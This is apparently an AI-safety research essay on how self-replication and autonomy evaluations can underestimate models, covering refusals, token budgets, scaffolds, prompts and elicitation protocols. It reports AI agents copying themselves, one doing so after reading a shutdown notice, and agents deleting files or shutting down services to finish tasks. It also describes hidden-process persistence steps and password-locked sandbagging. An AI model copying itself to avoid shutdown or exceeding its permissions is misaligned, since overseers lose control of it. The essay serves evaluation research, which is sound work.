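For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version on several biological tests that were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", and the final version for its autonomy assessment. Using the final version was defensible because the assessment dealt largely with automating AI research, and models have little reason to refuse ordinary research tasks. It would be a poor choice for testing replication, because a refusal-trained model might decline to install a copy of itself.

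Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that some of the model's weaknesses in scientific reasoning were worse in this version, and it modestly lowered its confidence in the assessment as a result. Part of the difference may be because the tested snapshot was earlier and had received less training than the final model.

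Evidence is mixed on whether removing refusals changes a model's capability. AISI's jailbreaks preserved most of the models' accuracy, but on question answering rather than long agent runs. Cruder methods can damage a model. *Behavior Beyond Text* alters models' internal activity to change how readily they refuse, and it discards results as artefacts when more than a quarter of the outputs are degenerate. An agent producing incoherent text would fail a replication subtask even if the original model could complete it.

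Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing both the ordinary and helpful-only models and using the higher score on each subtask. If only the ordinary model installs itself, the ability is still clearly there. Testing both takes roughly twice as many runs.

Helpful-only models are also riskier to handle. A thief could use one for harmful tasks without retraining it, and during a replication test it has one less barrier against doing real damage. Evaluators therefore need stronger containment, and developers have reason to limit who can use such models. Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In its account of testing Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published, METR reports having ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible but does not specify which version it received. Visible reasoning helps evaluators notice refusals,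 but it can't show what the model would have done if it had continued.

### Counting refusals separately

Evaluators who cannot get a helpful-only model can at least report refusals separately from other failures. METR now classifies refusals as spurious failures, which are easy to fix and do not reflect underlying capability.

Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, so developers have begun to use other models for it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The transcripts came from partly trained, final and helpful-only versions of the model. A single refusal rate for the whole sample could be low even if the final version refused often, so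 refusals should be counted separately for each version.

Excluding refused runs, as the success rates on Wizwand appear to do, can also make a model look less capable than it is. An agent that gets stuck early never reaches the step it would have refused, so its run counts as an ordinary failure, while a more successful run that reaches the step and ends in a refusal is excluded.

Reporting all the counts, including refusals, shows how much refusals could affect a success rate. If GPT-5.4's listed rate of 33% excludes refusals, its success rate had it not refused could have been anywhere from 15%, if none of the 46 refused runs would have succeeded, to 71%, if all of them would have. The counts alone give no reason to think 33% is the right figure.

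## Token budgets, run length and repeated attempts

When an agent runs out of tokens, its run gets the same mark as a refusal or a wrong answer. However, the evaluator chooses the token budget, and a larger one may let the same model succeed with the same prompt and tools.

### How a cap turns a solvable task into a failure

In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens towards the budget. Since each prompt repeats the earlier steps, the total grows much faster than the number of steps.

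Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model processes the whole history at every step. The first step uses 1,000 tokens and the hundredth uses 100,000, so a hundred steps use about 5 million. A cap of 2.5 million tokens allows about 70 steps, and a cap four times as large allows only about 140.

When a run reaches its cap, the scaffold stops the agent and the evaluator marks the work as it stands. Unless the evaluator gives partial credit, an agent that has rented a server, copied the files across and got halfway through installing the model gets the same mark as one that never worked out how to log in.

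Long tasks reach the token cap first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI cyber tasks. That number rose with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At those exponents, a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

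AISI also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures seem to grow faster than the fitted exponents imply, so the exact quantities are doubtful. On either estimate, a fixed cap can cut off long tasks while leaving short ones unaffected. The comparison covers only tasks that some agent solved, and unsolved tasks may need more tokens than the trend suggests.

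Evaluators can estimate the effect of a cap without repeating the test at every budget. They run the agent with a large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it solved the task. To find the score at any smaller budget, they count every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the resulting curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is only a lower bound.

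This method can mislead if agents know their budget. METR (2026) told agents how many tokens they had left, and warned that an agent with too few might "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the end, which would make the curve jump near the cap. An agent with 32 million tokens also has no reason to hurry at 5 million, so its curve may understate its performance under a real 5-million-token cap.

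### Context limits, compaction and clocks

A token budget limits the whole run, while a context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. The smallest context window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. In the example above, the history would fill that window after 200 steps, when the agent had used about 20 million tokens. Unless the scaffold shortened the history, the run would end there, and raising the token budget to 50 million would make no difference.

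When a run's history gets too long, scaffolds use compaction. The model summarizes the earlier steps, and the scaffold replaces those steps with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, which let runs continue far beyond the context window.

After compaction, the agent relies on its own notes. If a summary omits the address of a rented server, the agent may lose access to it. If the summary doesn't mention that an installation method failed, the agent may try the same method again. Someone reading only the end of the transcript could easily mistake either problem for a lack of skill.

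There is some evidence that compaction substantially hurts agents' performance. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The agents kept improving, but after the first few compactions they gained no more from continuing than they would have from starting afresh, and often less. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simple compacting scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold. That comparison is rough because METR had refined the compacting scaffold much less and did not run it on exactly the same tasks.

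Time and step limits can also end a run early. TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, normally allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, allow 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues removed these limits but still stopped any single command on their interactive benchmarks after 180 seconds.

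Time limits could matter more for replication than for most software tasks, because copying a large model between machines takes a long time but very few tokens. Under a 180-second limit, an agent would have to start a long download in the background and check on it later. An agent that didn't think of this would fail even if it knew how to install a model.

Readers often can't tell which limits applied. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% reported no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn cap.

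### What happened when AISI raised the caps

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested models on a subset of its private cyber tasks with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

Larger token budgets rarely changed results for models released before November 2025, because those models lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. Models released since then could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who capped runs at 10 million would have recorded no successes on them.

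AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not precisely separate the models' contribution to the gain from the scaffolds', although the comparison between older and newer models suggests that the model matters.

The gains were also large on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out many steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no plateau observed. At 10 million tokens, the best average on the larger range was 9.8 of 32 steps. A 59% increase would bring that to about 15.6 steps, still only about half of the task.

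No model AISI tested could finish this range with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models can finish it, though not reliably. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

McFadyen and colleagues' study is the broadest of the group, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task. It was told whether each answer was correct in five attempts and received only an acknowledgement in the other five. For the other two benchmarks, the study reused AISI's cyber results.

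The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
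| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the new budgets were less than double the old ones. AISI found that performance on both rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a more than 600-fold increase in budget had almost no effect.

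The study also recorded how each run ended. When the agent knew whether its answers were right, about 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failed runs stopped because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Recording how runs end on replication subtasks would be easy and would show how many failures a larger budget might have prevented.

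### The log-linear rule

AISI's success rates on cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, whether it goes from 5 million to 10 million tokens or from 25 million to 50 million. As a formula:

success at budget B = success at budget A + (gain per doubling) × log₂(B ÷ A)

A hypothetical model might succeed 20% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and gain five percentage points each time the budget doubles. A budget of 100 million tokens is 40 times larger, or about 5.3 doublings. That would add about 27 points, for a success rate of about 47%.

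The rule can't hold for very small or very large budgets, because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. The hypothetical model would reach 0% after four halvings, at about 156,000 tokens, and 100% after sixteen doublings, at about 164 billion. A real model's success rate would probably level off long before that upper limit, once the only unsolved tasks were faulty or beyond the model at any budget.

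The lower end of the budget range matters most for claims that a model cannot do a task. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the same trend held at smaller budgets, the success rate would reach zero at around 1 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would probably see repeated failures, even though the model might succeed 30% of the time with a larger budget.

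The rule describes a whole set of tasks better than it describes any one of them. AISI suggests that the curves rise smoothly because each larger budget lets the agent complete more of the tasks. On a single task, the success rate might stay at zero until the budget is large enough for the agent to finish, and then rise quickly. A replication subtask with no successes at 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens could therefore still be solvable at 50 million.

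### Why AISI kept a low cap for its trend

AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI uses a rate of 80% in its cyber work. It says the token cap understates what frontier models can do.

AISI keeps the cap because a constant budget makes results comparable between models and over time, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

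A fixed budget is a reasonable way to measure a trend, but a model's failure under one supports only the claim that it can't do the task within that budget. To claim that the model can't do the task at all, evaluators need to look for the most it can achieve, even if the budget this takes makes comparison with older models awkward.

A fixed cap can distort the trend as well, because newer models gain more from large budgets. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon for frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate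 what AI agents* (2026) gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

A developer that tested two generations of a model on replication subtasks at the same low budget could therefore see little change even if the newer one had improved a great deal. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

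AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model complete harder tasks. This would let evaluators keep the comparison at a low cap and still report what the model can do with a larger budget.

### Models that stop improving

METR's results give the best reason to doubt that budgets explain many failures. In February 2026, METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 using Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for software work. The curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the preliminary horizon barely changed. In this case, the curve's apparent rise did not predict a meaningful gain from a larger budget, perhaps because of the rush of submissions near the cap.

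METR had also given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, because its method of accessing the model used more tokens per action. The model used the tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

These results are compatible with AISI's because a plateau depends on the tasks and the scaffold as well as the model. METR tested software tasks, while AISI's largest gains came from cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues considered a model to have plateaued if its score rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. On the larger cyber range, two of five models had levelled off by the end of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached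 the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

A failure is better evidence of inability when performance has stopped improving with larger token budgets. If an agent has tried a subtask with 5, 10 and 32 million tokens and its transcripts show it repeating the same steps each time, doubling the budget again is unlikely to help. This conclusion would still apply only to that scaffold, since a better way of summarising the agent's history might allow performance to improve with budget again.

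More tokens can lower the score when the evaluator marks only the last answer. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Similarly, an agent on a replication subtask could get a server working and then break it while trying to improve it.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluators can also divide a budget among several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. METR's 2023 pilot allowed one attempt per task, so a model like this would have had an 80% chance of failing each task.

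Splitting a fixed token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to finish. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. Using ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten short attempts did not outperform the single long one until the total budget reached about 23 million tokens.

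Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Installing a model on a new machine is more like the software tasks than the exam questions because each step builds on earlier ones, so ten short attempts could all end before the installation is finished.

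Liu, Mang and colleagues worked out a way to decide when an agent should stop and start again. If two people attempt the same problem in the same way, one n times and the other m times, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first person therefore wins with probability n ÷ (n + m), so ten attempts beat one attempt 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, odds of ten to one equal a 400-point difference. Repeated fresh starts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

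An agent should continue if doing so gains more than this, and otherwise restart. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, researchers following this rule used three sessions and got a result 264 points better than one long session and 355 better than ten short ones. However, the rule applies to problems with continuous scores, and a pass-or-fail subtask gives an evaluator much less information about when to stop.

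A third option is to let the agent submit several answers within one attempt. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, this raised scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for some parts of replication, since an agent can check for itself whether a server responds, but less so for tasks where nobody would tell a real agent that it had made a mistake.

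More attempts can also raise scores through luck. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent on every task. It was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that this figure was biased upward because, after seeing the results, it picked whichever agent happened to do best on each task.

Counting any success as a pass is especially misleading when an agent has to complete several stages in a row. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each of four stages would probably pass every stage at least once if it tried each one ten separate times, but it would pass all four in a row in only about one of every 625 runs.

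The importance of an agent's first-try success rate depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that gets an installation error can usually try again, so the relevant figure is its chance of succeeding at least once. Failing a bank's identity check may trigger a fraud investigation, so the first-try success rate matters much more there. Evaluators could report both figures for each subtask.

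### Whether the extra tokens are realistic

An agent that survives on its own has to pay for its computing power. If it could complete a subtask only by spending more than it could earn, its ability would be of little use to it.

In AISI's tests, an average run at the 50-million-token cap cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Because failed attempts also cost money, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. A $10 run that works 5% of the time costs $200 per success. The cost per success tends to fall at first as the token budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then to rise as runs that will never succeed use more tokens.

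Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons why runs have become more expensive. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes a large budget look uneconomic. For example, fifty million tokens might be too expensive for a task that takes a person ten minutes but cheap for one that takes an expert two days.

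The objection is also weaker for replication than for ordinary work. An agent that has worked out how to install itself can save the commands and reuse them, so it spends tokens on the search only once. Someone else might also pay for the tokens, such as a person who has stolen the model's weights or a developer whose own systems the agent is using without permission. Evaluators could set the budget to suit the case they are assessing, but a cap based only on what an agent could earn would be too low for cases where someone else pays.

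### Applying the results to replication

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cyber, software and academic tasks, so applying it to replication is an inference. No published study appears to have run replication subtasks over a range of token budgets. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest. METR judged rogue replication unlikely by extrapolating from time horizons on software tasks. The plateau METR found beyond 5 million tokens supports that judgement, but only as far as software tasks resemble replication.

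Studies of self-replication don't establish how token budgets affect success. Raizada and colleagues report success on 65% of model-task pairs, but that figure doesn't show how many of the failures a larger budget would have prevented. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models and describes runs in "thinking steps", each of which is one query to the model. Step counts are a poor guide to token counts, because a late step with a long history to read can use far more tokens than an early one.

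The cyber results may carry over to some parts of replication. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. An agent installing a model can see at once whether the program runs, but an agent waiting for a company to approve its account may get no explanation if the application fails, and using more tokens won't get a reply.

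If that is right, larger budgets would help most with copying and installation and least with identity checks. Keeping access to a server might fall in between, since the agent can test a restart immediately but may not find out for days that someone has noticed it. Running each stage at 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, with the same compaction and no short time limits, would test this prediction. At AISI's average of about $10 per run at the largest budget, ten attempts at each of RepliBench's 20 evaluations would cost around $2,000 per model, although long waits and rented hardware would raise the total.

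## Prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A larger token budget does little to help an agent that has misunderstood its goal or cannot download a program it needs. Evaluators can also change the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the model, and each change affects a different part of a run.

| What evaluators change | What it affects | How a capable model could fail without it |
|---|---|---|
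| Prompt | What the agent thinks it should do | It copies its files and stops, because nobody told it that the copy had to run |
| Tools | What the agent can do | It knows which software to install but cannot download it |
| Scaffold | How the agent plans, remembers and recovers | It forgets the address of a server it rented |
| Fine-tuning | What the model is disposed and able to do | It explains how to install a model instead of installing one |

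AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips elicitation may in effect be testing a much smaller model than the developer built. AISI gives no separate figure for replication.

### What the prompt tells the agent

The prompt for a replication subtask has to make clear what counts as finished. Telling an agent to copy itself to a second machine could mean moving the files, starting the program or leaving a service that answers messages. An agent that settles for the easiest meaning fails if the marking requires the hardest, which it never attempted. This may have happened in the cluster test by Liu and colleagues, whose instructions did not mention the separate deployment that agents needed for the last milestone.

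A prompt can also mislead an agent about its task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the cyber evaluation in which agents acted against real people while attempting a hacking challenge, which AISI ran 122 times. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Such an agent may give up or break the rules, and either way evaluators learn little about whether it could have solved the challenge properly. AISI is now adding checks that the intended route works.

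Fixing a prompt is different from giving away part of the answer. In one biology test, AISI gave models the database keys for the genetic sequences they needed. In a harder version, they had to work out which sequences to look for. Passing the easier version shows only that a model can query the database correctly. Similarly, if a prompt contains the exact command that starts a model server, the task tests whether an agent can follow instructions rather than work out an installation.

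Whether such help is fair depends on the threat being assessed. An agent acting alone would have to find the command itself, but someone who had stolen the model's weights might know the command and supply it. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in how well they write prompts and judge outputs, and in how much computing power they have. A failure with a sparse prompt is therefore better evidence of what a novice using the model, or an agent acting alone, could do than of what an expert using it could do.

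Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance agreed by nine countries and the European Union, states that evaluators should always grade outputs the same way but may need to prompt each model differently to find out what it is capable of.

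### What tools make possible

An agent with an unrestricted command line can do anything its machine allows, but it has to write every command correctly. A specialised tool, such as a button that starts a server of a given size, prevents typing errors and shows the agent which steps matter. It may also rule out approaches its designer didn't think of.

Testing the same agent with the command line and with the specialised tools can help diagnose a failure. If it fails only with the command line, it can probably plan the installation but struggles with the commands. If it fails with both, the cause is more likely to be planning, the prompt or a refusal.

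The service that runs the model can also limit an agent. The Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or compress its weights to save computing power, and that software bugs or misconfigured chat templates can degrade its performance. A chat template marks where each message starts and ends, and a mistake in it can make a capable model produce muddled commands. This risk is especially relevant when evaluators host open-weight models themselves. The Network recommends checking a few results against the developer's published scores before testing begins.

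### SOCK's prompts and tools

Raizada and colleagues built SOCK so that evaluators could vary the prompt and the tools. A "tame" prompt describes the task indirectly, and a "bold" one states it directly. The "general" setting gives the agent an unrestricted command line, while the "specific" setting gives it specialised tools for the task. By default, SOCK uses tame prompts and the general setting.

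Running all four combinations would show how many failures came from indirect wording or the lack of a suitable tool. However, Raizada and colleagues give only one overall result for each model and do not report the effect of either setting separately.

They tested eight models on five tasks:

- copying the agent's own code within a folder;
- starting a new process;
- leaving a hidden process running;
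- scheduling a program to restart at regular intervals;
- copying the code to a neighbouring container, which is an isolated environment similar to a small virtual machine.

The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, and Grok 4 passed three. GPT-5 and the three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.1, passed two each.

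This pattern is hard to explain by ability alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, and most of the tasks need only a few commands. The weaker results could come from refusals, especially of the hidden process, or from agents misreading an indirect prompt. Raizada and colleagues do not count refusals in the paper. Each model also seems to have attempted each task only once, so some of the 14 failures could be due to chance.

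The scores and the pass counts do not fit together either. SOCK multiplies 100 points by several factors, most of which cannot exceed 1. For a failed task, one factor is at most 0.5. Another depends on how many generations of copies the agent makes, and because the suite allows only one generation, this factor is at most about 0.78. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so a model that fails three tasks can score at most:

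100 × 0.78 × 0.5^(3/5) ≈ 51

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is listed with a score of 52.76 and three failures. Unless the two figures describe different runs, at least one is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both score 34.81. The formula gives this score if SOCK counted no generations of copies, and if each model made full progress on the three tasks it failed and lost nothing for time, stealth or resources. Counting no generations lowers that factor from 0.78 to about 0.53. Either the models very nearly completed the tasks they failed, or SOCK did not measure progress properly.

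The successes also don't show that the models can copy their own weights. SOCK's default limits of about 1 gigabyte of disk space and 10 megabytes of network traffic are far too low for copying the weights of models like these. An agent passes by copying its code, and the copy would still depend on the original model.

### AISI's comparison of scaffolds

A scaffold might require a plan before each action, keep a file of notes or start a fresh attempt when the agent repeats itself. Without one, the model has to plan, keep track of its work and recover from repetition within a single growing history.

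AISI measured the effect of scaffolding on performance on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. It compared the strongest model available at each time, run in a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, with the strongest agent built outside AISI. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds added almost 40% to the average success rate.

AISI's wording leaves it unclear whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If the simple scaffold succeeded on 40% of tasks, a 40% relative increase would bring the rate to 56%, while a 40-point gain would bring it to 80%. Either would be large enough to change the conclusion of many capability tests.

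AISI also found that, historically, even the newest models in the simple scaffold did not match the best agents from the previous generation. A developer that tested a new model this way could have concluded that it could not do a task people were already doing with an older model.

The performance gap between simple scaffolds and the best ones appears to be narrowing in AISI's more recent tests. Newer models may need less help from scaffolds, but AISI says it is difficult to tell. The benchmark may instead be close to saturation, which would leave little room for a better scaffold to raise scores, or scaffold builders may not yet have adapted to the newest models.

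These results come from software work and may not apply to replication. An agent on SWE-bench works on one codebase and can often run tests to check its changes. A replicating agent must track several machines, accounts and login details, and may wait hours for a download. Its scaffold, especially its memory, could therefore matter more.

Public competition also helped to produce the best SWE-bench scaffolds, because many teams could try an idea, see their score and improve it. Nobody runs a similar public contest for replication, so the scaffolds in replication tests are probably further from the best possible. AISI's November 2024 bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds for dangerous capabilities was one way to bring in outside ideas.

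### Did a better scaffold produce self-replication?

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University make the strongest claim that earlier replication tests under-elicited models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of 32 systems copied themselves to another container and started the copy. Each system had ten attempts, and the best, including one built on Mistral Large, succeeded in 70% of them.

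OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication subtasks and reported that the models could complete only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues did not test those models, so their results do not show that OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini could replicate. They mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers.

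The argument against the earlier tests is indirect. Public rankings placed the open-weight models well below o1 and Gemini 1.0. If these weaker models could complete the whole process, the stronger ones should have managed the subtasks, so the earlier evaluators must have failed to bring out their full ability. This works only if the new task was at least as hard as the old ones, and in several ways it was easier:

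- The instruction contained the login details and the exact web address of a simulated cloud service.
- The service supplied a suitable machine with a powerful graphics processor, so the agent did not have to choose one or pay for it.
- The agent had access to its own weights, along with scripts for starting the model.
- There was no identity check.

One agent in METR's pilot failed the GPT-J task because it did not consider renting a smaller server, a failure that could not have happened in the Fudan test.

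Other parts of the task were harder than the developers' versions. The agent had to copy its own weights and scaffold, start both on the new machine and produce a copy that answered a greeting. The researchers gave no step-by-step instructions and deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list.

The scaffold gave the model only three actions: run a command, read a message from a background program, and finish. Its prompts were unusually demanding. Before each action, the model had to explain the current state, identify what was missing, record what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. Pan and colleagues thought this planning might help with long tasks, which is plausible. But they used the same scaffold for every model in their main results, so those results don't measure how much the planning helped.

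The results show that the scaffold was not enough without a capable model. Mistral Nemo failed all ten attempts with the same scaffold and task, and Mistral Large overcame obstacles about twice as often. In one successful run, Mistral Large could not start its model server because the machine did not recognise the command. It corrected the machine's settings, guessed where the server program was, read a file to find out why the guess was wrong, and searched the folders until it found the program.

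To separate the effects of the scaffold and the task, an evaluator would need to swap the scaffolds, running the developers' subtasks with the Fudan scaffold and the Fudan task with a minimal one. The subtasks that involve installing an old open model would work for closed models too, since the agent does not have to copy itself.

In a follow-up test with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, Pan and colleagues made the target machine harder to use by removing software, blocking required network ports or leaving too little disk space. The agent still succeeded, in some cases by shutting down other services or deleting files. So it did not need a machine that was ready to use, although the researchers still supplied the machine and the login details.

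In another reported run, an agent copied itself without explicit instructions to do so. The agent had read a notice saying that its system would shut down permanently, and its prompt asked it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation". That prompt comes close to asking for a copy, so the run is better evidence that the agent could come up with the idea of copying itself from an indirect prompt than that it would do so unprompted.

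The scaffold may also have caused some of the failures. When the history became too long, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages without summarising them. Several of the smaller models had context windows of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which a five-part analysis at every step would have filled quickly. Such a model might lose the record of which machine it had received before it finished copying its files. Low scores for those models could reflect the scaffold's poor memory management as well as weak technical skill.

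### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Evaluators need a systematic way to try these changes, because a long series of informal attempts can miss simple improvements or produce a score that depends on luck. In July 2025, AISI published a summary of the checklist its own teams use. Evaluators could follow its main steps in roughly this order:

1. Establish a baseline, such as the model's score with a simple scaffold.
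2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Find and fix egregious failures, and check that the agent is using its tools appropriately.
5. Try the prompting techniques that could help, including asking the model to reason step by step.
6. Keep the material used for improving the agent separate from the final test.
7. Report the changes that did not help as well as those that did.

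Suppose an agent installs a model in two of ten baseline runs. In the pilot, several runs ended because the agent could not reach a software repository, so the evaluators fix the connection. They then try a planning prompt, a notes file and a second copy of the model that reviews each step. If only the notes file helps, they include it in the final agent and record that the other two changes made no difference.

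Recording unsuccessful changes saves other teams from repeating them. It also strengthens an argument that a model can't do a task, because readers can only take into account the attempts that evaluators report. If evaluators have tried six reasonable scaffolds and none improved the model's score, the score is more likely to be near the model's limit than if they had tried only one.

The separation in step 6 guards against tuning to the test. Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt until the agent passes a particular task may end up with a prompt that works only there. The Network, which refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail, recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap:

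| Group | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Try things by hand and read the results |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Compare prompts, settings and other changes |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | Produce the final score, after all tuning has finished |

Evaluators should not look at the final group while tuning. The percentages are only a starting point, and the Network wrote them for automated question-and-answer tests, not for agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

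The split is hard to apply to a small replication suite. RepliBench has 20 evaluations, so the final group would contain only four to six. If these all happened to involve persistence, evaluators might tune a scaffold for buying servers and then test it on a different skill. A failure would partly show that the scaffold did not suit the new task. AISI's checklist covers this problem, known in machine learning as distribution shift.

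Making several versions of each subtask might work better. Evaluators could tune the agent on one cloud provider and test it on another, or change the operating system and the model it has to install. The tuning and test versions would then both cover every stage of replication.

Tuning to the test inflates scores, which is a serious problem when comparing models or showing that a model can replicate in new conditions. It is less of a problem when arguing that a model lacks an ability. If an agent still fails a subtask after evaluators have tuned its prompt on that subtask, the failure is stronger evidence of inability than it would be without the tuning.

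### Fine-tuning and hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can affect behaviour that no prompt or scaffold can change. It can teach the model to act instead of giving advice, to use a particular tool correctly, or to keep working after an error.

Researchers can measure how well elicitation methods work by hiding an ability they know a model has. They train the model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know how well the model performs with the password, they can tell how much a method has missed. This is impossible with an ordinary failed subtask, where the model's full ability is unknown.

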